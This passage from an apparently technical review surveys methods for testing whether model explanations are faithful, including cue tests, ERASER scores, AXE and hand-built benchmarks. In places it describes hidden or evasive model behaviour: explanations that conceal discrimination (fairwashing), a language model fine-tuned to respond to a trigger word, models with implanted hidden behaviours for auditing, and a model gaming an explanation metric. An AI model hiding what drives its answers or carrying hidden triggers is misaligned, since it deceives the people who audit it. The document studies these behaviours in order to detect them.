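However, phi-CCT depends heavily on *k*. On one dataset, only 1.4% of the insertions changed the answer of Qwen2.5-72B. When so few words are impactful, most of the words that explanations mention made no difference, and a high false-positive rate lowers the correlation much more than a low true-positive rate does. Suppose, for example, that a model's brief explanations mention 50% of the impactful words and 10% of the others, while its exhaustive ones mention 90% and 40%.

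| Share of insertions that change the answer | phi-CCT, brief | phi-CCT, exhaustive |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| 1.4% | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Exhaustive explanations score higher than brief ones when half the insertions matter and lower when few do, even though the model explains itself the same way in both cases. Siegel and colleagues found that both CCT and phi-CCT favoured brief explanations in their data, which they attribute to impactful words being rare. The preference therefore comes largely from the researchers' choice of insertions.

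Their second metric, F-AUROC, removes this dependence. They ask each model for explanations at five levels of detail, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for each level. They add points for the two trivial strategies of mentioning nothing and mentioning everything, and the metric is the area under the outer boundary of all these points. It ranges from 0.5, for mentions that carry no information, to 1. The invented model would get about 0.8 however rare the impactful words are. Brevity alone no longer raises or lowers a model's score. A model scores higher if its short explanations mention impactful words and its longer ones add the remaining impactful words before irrelevant ones.

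By this measure, larger models within a family gave more faithful explanations, and models that were better at the tasks tended to score higher. Siegel and colleagues warn that this may not hold when a model has a reason to hide what influenced it. On commonsense questions, people would probably accept an accurate model's real reasons anyway.

Shorter reasoning doesn't always reveal much less about what influenced an answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three models to reason in fewer words, then tested them with cues such as a user's political leanings or the supposed view of most doctors. The models mostly acknowledged the cues about as often as before, even when their reasoning was much shorter, but did so less often under very heavy compression. Acknowledging that a suggestion influenced an answer may take only a sentence, while listing every fact that affected a diagnosis would take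 far more.

Siegel and colleagues can calculate a false-positive rate only because they count a word as unimportant if inserting it doesn't change the answer. That is a weaker standard than Bürger and colleagues would accept. A word might lower a model's confidence from 95% to 60% without changing its answer, and an explanation that mentioned it would then count as a false positive. CCT handles such cases better because it uses the size of the change in confidence. Most insertions had very little effect, so the weaker standard may not distort the comparison much.

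Siegel and colleagues also note that a model trained on these metrics might learn to exploit the test by mentioning only adjectives and adverbs, since the inserted words are always one or the other. Like the cue tests, this test doesn't check the other reasons in the explanation.

### Errors in detecting a mention

All these scores also require a person or an automated method to decide whether an explanation mentions the factor. Siegel and colleagues search the explanation for the inserted word or another form of it. This takes little effort and is reproducible, but an explanation that just repeats the question will contain the word without presenting it as a reason.

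Eftekharizadeh used five word patterns to detect mentions of the expert, then checked the results by hand. For the main model, 35 of the 41 detected mentions were genuine. The six errors all came from one group of questions about a specialist. To find mentions that the patterns had missed, Eftekharizadeh searched the 8,464 explanations from four models with much broader patterns and read every candidate. This turned up eight more, seven of which had been missed because a 48-token limit cut the explanation off just before the word for the expert. The limit therefore lowered the count of mentions, but eight cases are far too few to affect the conclusion.

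Bürger and colleagues used a language model as the judge, which let them distinguish between using a fact and repeating it. The judge's labels matched their own about 93% to 95% of the time, on 498 labels from 30 chains of thought. For every factor with a poor score, they also read 10 chains of thought in which the judge had found no influence, and agreed with it each time. But a judge that missed an acknowledgement in a quarter of such cases would still have about a 6% chance of making no errors in a sample of 10. The agreement on the larger set makes such a high error rate unlikely, but checking more of the apparent omissions would be worthwhile because the main result depends on them.

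Different judges can also disagree about the same text. Fu and colleagues had three language models read identical responses from Qwen3.5-4B before any extra training. Its score, out of 100, was 60 with Llama 3.3 as the judge, 69 with Qwen3-32B and 76 with GPT-OSS-120B. The gap of about 15 points is larger than any average gain from training they report for that model on the same measure (3 to 9 points). Scores from different judges therefore can't be compared directly, even on the same test.

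### Do these tests suit self-explanations?

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for explanations that language models give of their own answers. Many of these tests are intervention tests, but language models can give different answers to the same input, and a trivial edit such as removing a comma can change the result. The models may also ignore the input and answer from what they learned in training.

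Cue tests can deal with much of the randomness by sampling many responses, as Bürger and colleagues do. They also report a factor only if it affected more than five cases from the same class, which makes the result less likely to come from the wording of one prompt. Their experiments took a lot of computing, around 5,000 hours on high-end chips. Knowledge from training is less of a problem when the cue names an arbitrary wrong answer, because the model has no other reason to favour that answer and researchers can use runs without the cue to measure how often it does so anyway.

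The objection is stronger against attempts to show that a stated reason is false. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that if a prediction stays the same after the words an explanation credits are removed, the explanation doesn't reflect the true basis of the decision. But suppose a film review complains about both the plot and the acting, and a model calls it negative because of the plot. Without that complaint, the model could still call the review negative because of the acting. Its original explanation would have been right, but the test would count it as a false positive. To rule this out, researchers would need a task built so that they know which factors can affect the answer.

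## Do scores that need no annotation remove the problem?

Evaluators can score an extract without any human marks by deleting text and running the model again. ERASER uses two scores of this kind. Let *m*(*x*) be the model's confidence in its original answer given the full text *x*, let *r* be the extract, and let *x*∖*r* be the text that remains without it. Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$$

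Suppose a model's confidence in its answer is 0.90 on the full text, 0.85 on the extract alone and 0.40 without the extract. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and a low value is good because the extract supports the answer almost as well as the full text does. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, and a high value is good because the model's confidence depended on the extract. The names resemble the terms for sufficient and comprehensive annotations, but both scores measure only the model's behaviour, so they would be the same if nobody had annotated the text.

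However, they do little to discourage surplus text. If the extract is the whole text, sufficiency is 0, the ideal value. Comprehensiveness is then the confidence on the full text minus the confidence on an empty one. For a model that chooses among three labels and assigns them equal probability when it has no text, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.33 = 0.57. Extracting everything therefore scores better than the original extract on both measures.

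DeYoung and colleagues deal with this by fixing the length of the explanation, at least for methods that give every token an importance score. In one version, they take as many top-scoring tokens as annotators marked on average in that dataset. In the other, they take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results. A surplus token then counts against the explanation, because it takes the place of one that might have mattered.

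Setting the length of an extract to the average length of human-marked evidence makes the score depend on annotation again. In ERASER's clinical-trial articles, a length based on the original marks would be less than a third of one based on the exhaustive marks. Averaging the score over fixed percentages of the document avoids this, but it still doesn't show how much of an extract is unnecessary. If only 20 tokens in a 1,000-token document affect the answer, the top 10% must include at least 80 that don't, whichever method chose them.

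These scores can also rank methods very differently than agreement with human marks does. The table gives ERASER's results for one classifier on film reviews. Agreement is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when marked tokens get higher importance scores than unmarked ones.

| Source of the importance scores | Agreement with human marks | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
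|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attention (weights inside the classifier) | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients (sensitivity to small changes) | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random numbers | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME runs the classifier on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple model to the results. Its scores agreed with the human marks barely better than random numbers did, yet it came first on the other two measures. This is possible because an explanation can reflect how the classifier works (faithfulness) without matching the human marks (plausibility). But LIME may also have an advantage on those two measures, since they test explanations by altering the input, which is also how LIME produces its scores.

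### Unnatural inputs

A review with a fifth of its words missing is unlike anything in a classifier's training data. The classifier's confidence may fall because the text is garbled, even if the missing words were not evidence.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that these scores can be manipulated. They greatly improved a model's sufficiency and comprehensiveness without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary test inputs. The gain presumably came from how the model responded to the texts with words removed, which no user would submit.

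Retraining a model on extracts can help separate the effect of lost evidence from that of unfamiliar text. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) measured the accuracy of RoBERTa, then a standard language model for classification, on full texts and on only the words or sentences that people had marked. They retrained it on the marked text and measured again. Accuracy on marked text improved for four of six datasets, most clearly for e-SNLI, so unfamiliarity probably explains part of the loss of accuracy there.

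On MultiRC, the model without retraining was more accurate when given only the marked sentences, although its confidence in its original answers fell by about 15 percentage points on average. Lower confidence therefore doesn't always mean the extract lacks something important. The model may have been overconfident, or the rest of the text may have skewed its predictions.

### Human marks can score badly

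Carton and colleagues mainly wanted to know how well human marks do on these scores, because other evaluations treat those marks as the gold standard. They used the film reviews, FEVER, MultiRC and e-SNLI from ERASER, along with SST and WikiAttack. On each dataset, they trained RoBERTa, an LSTM (a smaller neural network) and two simpler classifiers (logistic regression and a random forest). They reported sufficiency as 1 minus the fall in confidence, so higher is better for both scores.

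RoBERTa was generally the most accurate classifier, but in five of the six datasets, human marks had lower sufficiency for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or the random forest. Comprehensiveness was between 0.3 and 0.5 for RoBERTa and far lower for the two simple classifiers. The same marks can therefore score higher or lower depending on the classifier, and a more accurate classifier doesn't always produce a higher score.

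Some low scores were due to incomplete annotation. For the FEVER claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, the marked text left out the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.005. In a WikiAttack comment with two insults, only one was marked. Sufficiency was 1.0, but comprehensiveness was 0.001 because the unmarked insult was enough for the classifier to make the same prediction. High sufficiency with very low comprehensiveness could therefore help evaluators find documents with unmarked evidence.

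In other cases the classifier was responsible. A friendly WikiAttack comment had no marks because it contained no attack, and this empty extract had a sufficiency of 0.971. The classifier predicts "no attack" even when it has no text, so the score doesn't measure how good the marks are.

To correct for such defaults, Carton and colleagues measure how much the full text raises confidence compared with an empty text, which they call the null difference. Let *S* and *C* be sufficiency and comprehensiveness on their scale, with both limited to the range from 0 to 1. Then

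$$d = \max\big(0,\ m(x) - m(\varnothing)\big), \qquad S_{\text{norm}} = \frac{S-(1-d)}{d}, \qquad C_{\text{norm}} = \frac{C}{d}$$

They also limit the corrected scores to between 0 and 1. In the case from the start of this section, *S* is 0.95 and *C* is 0.50. If the model's confidence on an empty text is 0.33, *d* is 0.57 and the corrected scores are about 0.91 and 0.88. If that confidence is 0.80, *d* is only 0.10 and corrected sufficiency drops to 0.50, because the extract recovers only half of the confidence that the full text adds.

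The correction sharply lowered sufficiency for WikiAttack's harmless comments. It also removed a difference in comprehensiveness between FEVER's supported and refuted claims, which suggests the difference came from the classifier's default answer.

The correction doesn't help with surplus text. If the extract is the whole text, *S* is 1 and *C* equals *d*, so both corrected scores are 1. Carton and colleagues recognize that an extract can be full of irrelevant words and still score well, so they propose a separate check: delete a growing share of the extract at random, from none of it to all of it, and measure how quickly the two scores fall.

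| Sufficiency falls | Comprehensiveness falls | What this suggests about the extract |
|---|---|---|
| Quickly | Quickly | It is brief |
| Slowly | Quickly | It repeats evidence |
| Slowly | Slowly | It contains irrelevant words |
| Quickly | Slowly | Its words work only in combination |

By this test, the human annotations for film reviews, SST and WikiAttack contain a lot of repetition, while those for e-SNLI and MultiRC contain words that depend on one another. The results are not always clear. For FEVER, both scores fell quickly, which Carton and colleagues attribute to irrelevance, although by their own scheme this pattern would indicate brevity. The check can suggest that an extract is padded, but it doesn't identify the surplus words.

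### Predicting the model from similar cases

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose a score called AXE that requires neither human marks nor altered inputs. It is for tables of data, such as loan applications, where a model answers yes or no and an explanation gives each column, or feature, an importance score. Rawal and colleagues base it on three principles:

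- **Local contextualization:** the best explanation may differ from one case to the next, so evaluators shouldn't compare every explanation with the same list of important features.
- **Model relativism:** the best explanation may differ from one model to the next, even for the same input. An answer key that belongs to the input can't allow for this.
- **On-manifold evaluation:** the score should depend only on how the model treats realistic data. Deleting or randomly changing features violates this principle.

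AXE then works as follows:

1. Take one row of the table and select the *n* features with the largest importance scores in its explanation, ignoring whether they are positive or negative.
2. Drop all other features from the table.
3. Find the *k* other rows that are most similar on the features that remain.
4. Use the model's answers for those rows to predict its answer for the chosen row.
5. Repeat this for every row, using that row's own explanation. AXE is the share of predictions that match the model's actual answers.

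If an explanation names the right features, the model should give the same answer for rows with similar values for those features. Rawal and colleagues took this idea from user studies in which useful explanations were those that helped people predict what a model would do.

They illustrate it with four clusters of points centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). The model answers yes if the first feature is positive and ignores the second. For the point (2, 2), an explanation that names the first feature scores about 1.0, because all the points with a similar first value get a yes. An explanation that names the second feature scores about 0.5, because the points with a similar second value come from two clusters with opposite answers.

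PGI, an existing score, randomly alters the features an explanation marks as important and measures how much the model's output changes. In this example, both explanations score 0 until the alterations are large enough to make the first feature negative. By then, many of the altered points no longer resemble the data.

Rawal and colleagues next compared AXE with eight existing metrics on four datasets, using two kinds of model and seven explanation methods, one of which assigned importance at random. AXE gave broadly similar results whether it used one, three, five or nine neighbours. PGI and its counterpart PGU, which changes the features named as *un*important, ranked the random explanations particularly highly. According to Rawal and colleagues, none of the eight metrics reliably distinguished random explanations from the others. They rescaled each metric's scores to make them comparable,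 so the results show how the methods compare but not how large the original differences were.

### Explanations that hide discrimination

Rawal and colleagues also tested AXE on "fairwashing", in which an explanation conceals that a model discriminates. LIME and a similar method, SHAP, explain a decision by running the model on invented inputs close to the real one. A dishonest lender could build a model that uses gender for real applicants but switches to a harmless feature, called a foil, when an input looks invented. LIME or SHAP would then rank the foil as the most important feature, although the model never used it for a real applicant.

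The test covered ten such models on three datasets about credit and crime. For each model, Rawal and colleagues wrote explanations that each named a single feature as important, then checked whether the one naming the protected feature (gender or race) scored higher than every foil. AXE passed in all ten cases, PGI in seven and PGU in three. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) reports the same ten results, so it doesn't add an independent test.

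The results are good evidence that AXE is robust to the manipulation of invented inputs. But the task also suited AXE, because these models used only the protected feature, which predicted their outputs almost perfectly and scored between 0.955 and 1. A model that gave gender a small weight among many other features would be harder to detect.

### Does AXE penalize a wrongly named feature?

In the fairwashing test, every explanation that named a foil also left out the protected feature, so each wrong explanation contained both a false positive and a false negative. The low scores therefore don't show that AXE would have penalized the false positive on its own.

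The score may not fall when an explanation names a feature that the model ignores. In the example with four clusters, suppose an explanation names both features and *n* is 2. The points most similar to (2, 2) all come from its own cluster and all get a yes, so the explanation still scores about 1.0, although the model ignores the second feature. In messier data, an irrelevant feature could bring in less suitable neighbours and lower the score, but how much, if at all, would depend on the data.

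Rawal and colleagues also suggest combining the scores for every value of *n*. In this example, an explanation that ranks the ignored feature first would then average 0.75, while one that ranks it second would still score 1.0. AXE uses only the order of the features, so importance scores of 0.99 and 0.01 do as well as 0.51 and 0.49. This is awkward because Rawal and colleagues criticize older metrics for giving the same score to many different explanations that rank features in the same order.

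Correlated features are a more serious problem. Suppose a lender's model uses only gender, and an applicant's job title predicts gender almost perfectly. An explanation that names the job title would score nearly as well as one that names gender. By AXE's standard this is hardly a mistake, since a good explanation names the features that best predict the model's answers. But the explanation would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the model *uses* gender. To find out, the auditor would have to change the gender and keep the job title the same, which creates the kind of unrealistic input that on-manifold evaluation rules out.

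AXE scores also need a baseline. Rawal and colleagues treat about 0.5 as the score of an uninformative explanation, but this holds only if the model predicts both outcomes equally often. If it predicts no for 75% of applicants, a large group of neighbours chosen on an irrelevant feature will usually predict no too, and be right about 75% of the time. This could partly explain why the foils in the fairwashing test scored between 0.68 and 0.77.

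AXE assumes that the table contains enough similar rows and that there is a sensible way to measure similarity. It would be hard to apply to highlighted words, because the words that explain one document may not appear in any other.

### When scores disagree

An evaluator who accepts these limits still has to choose a score, and that choice can decide which explanation wins. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare sufficiency and comprehensiveness with a third score, infidelity. It tests whether the importance scores predict how much the model's output changes. If the evaluator removes one feature at a time, it is

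$$\text{infidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(\phi_j - \big[m(x) - m(x \setminus \{j\})\big]\Big)^2$$

where *N* is the number of features and φ<sub>*j*</sub> is the importance that the explanation gives to feature *j*. Lower is better.

Their example is a model with four features and a confidence of 1 when all are present. Removing feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers its confidence by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 or 0.05, respectively. Three explanations assign different importance to the features. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the extract is each explanation's two most important features. The table converts the published numbers to a scale from 0 to 1, which doesn't affect any ranking.

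| Importance of features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 2 and 3 | 0.064 | **0.65** | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | **0.95** |

Each explanation does best on one score. Feature 1 matters most when the others are present, but features 1 and 2 alone give a confidence of only 0.05, so extracting them does very poorly on sufficiency. Removing features 3 and 4 has the largest effect because it leaves only features 1 and 2.

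Shanklin and colleagues argue that these scores test different claims. A highlight could mean that the answer depends on the highlighted words or that those words are enough to support it, and one can be true without the other. None of the scores contains a measurement error. The researchers consider "faithfulness" incomplete until someone decides which claim the explanation makes, and they think that decision should depend on what people will use the explanation for.

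They apply this to the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. A notice has to give the principal reasons for the decision. Under official guidance, a lender may not name a factor that its scoring system didn't use or leave out a principal reason, so both false positives and false negatives matter.

In one example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method proposed by researchers at Wells Fargo would split the 4 points equally between credit history and credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting missed payments or inquiries would. Whether inquiries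 belong in the notice depends on whether a principal reason is one with a large share of the score or one that the applicant could most usefully correct.

Infidelity comes closest to penalizing false positives directly. If removing a feature doesn't change the model's output, any importance an explanation gives it counts as an error, whatever else the explanation includes. But in a case like the film review that criticized both the plot and the acting, removing one reason at a time may change nothing, and infidelity would then count both real reasons as errors. Removing both together would show that they matter. However, a document with 80 sentences has more than 10<sup>24</sup> possible combinations, so evaluators can't try them all, and they won't know which to try unless they built the task themselves.

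## Can tests be built in which false positives are known?

Researchers who build the task themselves can make some features irrelevant to the answer. An explanation that includes one of those features is then wrong, and nobody has to judge it afterwards. With this constructed ground truth, the correct items are determined by how the researchers made the data or the model, not by annotators.

### Datasets with a planted signal

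*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical collection of X-rays in which a cancer centre stamps the time on its images and a general hospital doesn't. A model could learn to diagnose cancer from the timestamp, or it could ignore the timestamp and detect tumours, so adding a timestamp to the cancer images isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

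They address this by making everything else in the image less useful for predicting the label. They keep each image's original label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise, then add the artificial mark according to the new label. Without the mark, no model can expect an accuracy above max(*r*, 1 − *r*). At *r* = 0.5, the new labels are independent of the original ones, so only the mark carries information about them. The odds of getting 95% of 200 test images right by luck are less than 1 in 10<sup>43</sup>, so a model that does this must be using the mark.

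Earlier tests lacked this step. In one of them, each picture showed a dog or a bird against a background that always matched the animal, and the designers took the background to be the only correct explanation. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same pictures and found that it was accurate with the background alone, the animal alone or both, so an explanation that named the animal might have been right.

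For their own test, they gave photographs of similar bird species random labels, then altered part of each image in one of the two classes, for example by blurring it or adding a watermark, and left the other class unchanged. About 70 of the 100 models they trained had an accuracy above 95%. They then applied five methods that assign importance to every pixel and checked how much of the importance fell inside the region that the alteration could affect. Nearly all of it should have, because the pixels outside that region carried no information about the label. SHAP did best, but where the region covered 40% of the image, it put only 69% of the importance there on average.

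The region counted as correct has to include places where a watermark is missing. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a model can recognize a negative image by its empty top edge. If an explanation highlights that edge, scoring it as a false positive would treat a correct explanation as wrong.

Zhou and colleagues also tested models that select a few words from a text and pass only those to a classifier. They gave beer reviews random labels and changed the articles in one half of each review to "a" or "the", depending on the label. In the other half, they changed all the articles to one chosen at random. The models were more than 97% accurate and selected almost nothing but articles. But those trained by reinforcement learning often picked articles from the uninformative half and missed some from the informative half. These false positives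 are easy to count, and they would mislead a reader more than a random noun because they look like the real reason.

### Suppressor variables

Some features tell a model nothing about the answer on their own but still help it. Suppose one sensor reads a signal *s* that determines the answer, plus some background noise *b*, and a second sensor reads only the noise:

$$x_1 = s + b, \qquad x_2 = b, \qquad x_1 - x_2 = s$$

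The second sensor is unrelated to the answer, yet a model that subtracts it recovers the signal exactly. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. A patch of background in a photograph could be one if it shows how bright the light was.

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) count any importance given to a suppressor as a false positive. They define a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the answer or the designers built in such an association. They cite an earlier proof that, in a linear example with two features, many popular methods can give a suppressor arbitrarily high importance.

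Whether this is a mistake depends on what the explanation is for. Highlighting *x*<sub>2</sub> would mislead a doctor who wants to know which parts of a scan are related to a disease. But an engineer who wants to know what the model uses would need it included, because changing *x*<sub>2</sub> changes the output. The definition is therefore better for testing whether an explanation identifies evidence for the answer than for testing whether it shows what the model uses.

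To create suppressors in images, Clark and colleagues placed T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on noisy backgrounds of 64 by 64 pixels and trained models to classify them. In one version, every background pixel was independent of the others. In another, they smoothed the noise, so that pixels next to a shape revealed something about the noise underneath it. They compared 16 explanation methods, partly by the share of all importance that fell on the shapes:

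$$\text{importance mass accuracy} = \frac{\text{importance given to the shapes}}{\text{importance given to the whole image}}$$

This score excludes misses by design because a model might tell a T from an L using only one end of the shape, and an explanation that named only that end would then be correct. Unlike with annotated evidence, the false positives here are known by definition and the misses are uncertain.

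Smoothed backgrounds lowered the scores in most cases. In two of the four classification problems, nearly every method did worse on them than a simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the model at all. Clark and colleagues attribute the drop to suppressors, but they also chose the strength of the shapes separately for each type of background. In three of the four problems, the shapes were fainter relative to the smoothed noise than to the independent noise, which could account for part of the drop.

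### Models built by hand

Even after a careful change to the data, a trained model may do something its designers didn't intend. Setting the weights by hand removes this uncertainty. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) does this for small neural networks. Each network is paired with artificial data and designed to test one kind of behaviour, much as programmers test one function at a time.

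One of these networks chooses between classes and receives some features that add the same amount *b* to every class's score. The network converts the scores *z* into probabilities, and *b* cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_k+b}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+b}} = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a feature cannot affect the prediction, any importance it receives is a false positive. Lee and colleagues tested seven methods on such features, and six had an error of zero. The seventh, DeepLIFT, had an average error of 62.9 because its implementation in Captum, a widely used software library, departed from the original design and applied a normalization at the wrong step. Correcting this brought the error to zero. Without a known answer, an evaluator would have had trouble telling this bug from an unusual model.

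Most of the package's other tests for tabular data don't isolate false positives. Many report the average squared difference between the assigned importance and the correct value, which treats overestimates and underestimates alike. In one test, where some features cancel the effect of others, the errors ranged from 0.055 for a method that samples many combinations of features to 0.470 for KernelSHAP. These figures don't show whether the methods gave features importance they didn't have or missed importance they did have.

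Lee and colleagues also include trained models, for which the ground truth quickly becomes less reliable. They fine-tuned a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a certain word appeared in the prompt. A second version did this more reliably but had become worse at other tasks. The table shows how well five methods singled out the trigger word, with 1 as the best score.

| Method | First version | More reliable version |
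|---|---:|---:|
| Feature ablation (removes parts of the input in turn) | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.01 | 0.04 |

The methods ranked in the same order on both versions, but they all scored close to zero on the first. The model in that version may also have responded to other words, in which case the methods were not wrong to name them. We can safely attribute a low score to the method only on the second version.

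The same question arose with image models. When certain shapes usually appeared on certain backgrounds, a convolutional network learned to use the background, and explanations assigned about half the importance to it. With balanced backgrounds, about 95% went to the shape. But for a vision transformer, another type of image model, only around 70% went to the shape even with balanced backgrounds. Lee and colleagues suspect that the transformer attends to parts of the image that a convolutional network would ignore. If so, at least some of the importance assigned outside the shape was accurate.

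Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, use hand-set weights on real molecules. They built 14 graph neural networks, which represent atoms as points and bonds as links and pass numbers between neighbours. Each network detects one chemical pattern. The message from atom *i* to atom *j* is

$$m_{ij} = u_i \odot v_j \odot w_{ij}$$

where *u*<sub>*i*</sub>, *v*<sub>*j*</sub> and *w*<sub>*ij*</sub> are lists of numbers that the network computes from the sending atom, the receiving atom and the bond, using the hand-set weights and replacing any negative number with zero. Because the three parts are multiplied entry by entry, an entry is zero if the sender, the receiver or the bond is of the wrong kind. Several rounds of such messages work like a logic circuit. The networks made no errors on millions of molecules from the PubChem database, including more than 5 million without the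 pattern for each network.

The researchers then tested whether seven explanation methods ranked every atom in the pattern above every other atom. They used two versions of each network, which make the same correct decisions and differ only in the last step. One takes the maximum activation in the molecule, and the other combines the activations of all atoms with a smooth version of "or". Integrated Gradients ranked the atoms perfectly for 11 of the 14 patterns with the smooth "or" but for only one with the maximum. PGExplainer and SubgraphX, two methods made for graphs, did not rank the atoms perfectly for any pattern with either version.

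Matuszek and colleagues could trace individual false positives to their cause. In one molecule, Integrated Gradients gave a carbon atom outside the pattern more importance than some atoms inside it, although scaling that atom's input alone from zero to its real value never changed the prediction. The method scales all the inputs together and adds up the model's sensitivity along the way, and the carbon atom raised the output for a short stretch near the decision threshold. No real molecule contains a fraction of an atom, so the importance came from inputs that cannot occur. The researchers made the problem much worse by adding redundant messages to one network, without changing its decisions on real molecules.

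They also tested molecules that lack the pattern, where no atom should stand out. The methods almost always passed, and PGExplainer failed on only one of 140,000 molecules. But a method can pass this test by highlighting nothing. When the pattern was present, PGExplainer often did no better than chance at finding it, and for some networks it gave every atom the same score.

Both benchmarks show that a method can report a feature as relevant when it had no effect, but neither can show how often such errors occur in ordinary models. Matuszek and colleagues warn against using their benchmark to rank methods, because the networks have an unusual design and the results depend on details as small as the last step. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge the gap between handmade and real networks.

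### Testing claims about ordinary behaviour

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic and its fellows programme tried to build a test with known false positives from behaviour that nobody planted. Their pipeline, CHIVE, looks for unexpected responses to mostly real user prompts. An AI model flags an odd behaviour, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit, usually across 30 responses.

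Google's Gemma 3 was asked to explain code containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the parameters to "a" and "b", it made this mistake in only 1 of 30. Removing all the surrounding code but keeping the original names made almost no difference, with an error rate of about 93%. The correct explanation for the mistake is therefore the parameter names, and an explanation that blamed the surrounding code would be a false positive.

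Each investigation supplies up to two true and two false claims that a certain edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. The false claims are plausible because the investigator thought each one worth testing.

Claude Opus 4.8, given only the conversation and the claim, was right about 73% of the true claims and 74% of the false ones for Gemma. The researchers then let it use tools that read Gemma's internal activations. One of them, a natural-language autoencoder, describes an activation in words. From the published rates and the numbers of claims (682 true and 612 false), one can work out precision as well:

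| What Opus 4.8 could use | True claims accepted (recall) | False claims rejected | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The conversation only | 73% | 74% | 76% |
| The conversation and the autoencoder | 63% | 81% | 79% |

The autoencoder made Opus more likely to say that an edit would have no effect, so Opus accepted fewer false claims but missed more true ones, and its overall accuracy fell from about 73% to 72%. With the autoencoder, Opus would have scored clearly worse on a benchmark that counted only misses and better on one that counted only false positives. None of the three tools helped overall, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with them than Opus did.

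The value of counting both errors is even clearer when a small model predicts its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B its answers to questions in which a user had stated an opinion, and asked whether removing the opinion would change the answer. The untrained model answered yes every time, so its recall was perfect, but it was wrong in every case where the opinion had made little or no difference. After training on claims from CHIVE, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. For hints added to exam questions, the trained model still answered yes in 53% of the cases where the hint hadn't mattered.

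Stronger models can make the same mistake in their own words. When the researchers asked Opus why Qwen3-8B had given its answer, Opus attributed the answer to the user's opinion in all 300 cases, although the opinion had changed the answer in only half of them. In the other 150, Qwen would mostly have given the same answer without it. But the opinion may still have been one of two sufficient reasons, like the plot and the acting in the film review, so a false claim about a feature doesn't prove that the feature played no part.

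### What the missing middle leaves out

Edits that changed the behaviour by between 15 and 50 points never become claims, because a single cutoff at 30 would mislabel many claims. With 30 responses before the edit and 30 after, the 95% margin of error on the change can reach about 25 points, so an edit with a measured effect of 30 points could have a true effect of 10 or 50.

The drawback is that the scoring rule leaves out partial causes, and the `randomNum` case has several. When the investigator named the parameters "upper" and "lower", Gemma's error rate fell from 87% to 57%. When it asked Gemma to look for bugs, the rate fell to 43%. A good explanation might mention these drops of 30 and 44 points, but the rule doesn't classify claims about either as true or false. A comment explaining what the parameters do lowered the rate by 14 points, so a claim about it would count as false, even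 though the comment may have helped a little.

The rule also leaves out many uncommon behaviours. If a behaviour occurs in 40% of responses, an edit that eliminates it lowers the rate by only 40 points, which is too little to count as true. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this and would need more responses per edit to include such cases.

Accuracy is probably higher on the remaining claims than it would be on everything an explanation might mention. The main results also exclude claims with a vague mechanism, edits that changed several things at once, and effects that didn't recur when another agent made the same edit. About a tenth of the claims failed that last check, so even a change of 50 points can depend on the exact wording. When the researchers restored all of these, scores fell by a few points, but the middle range was still missing and is likely to be harder.

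### Implanted behaviours and extra findings

Another way to get a known answer is to train a model to have a hidden behaviour and ask an auditor to find it. AuditBench, released in February 2026, has 56 such models with 14 kinds of implanted behaviour. If an auditor doesn't report the implanted behaviour, that is a known miss. But if the auditor reports some other oddity, the designers can't assume that it is a false positive, because the model may have behaviours they didn't implant.

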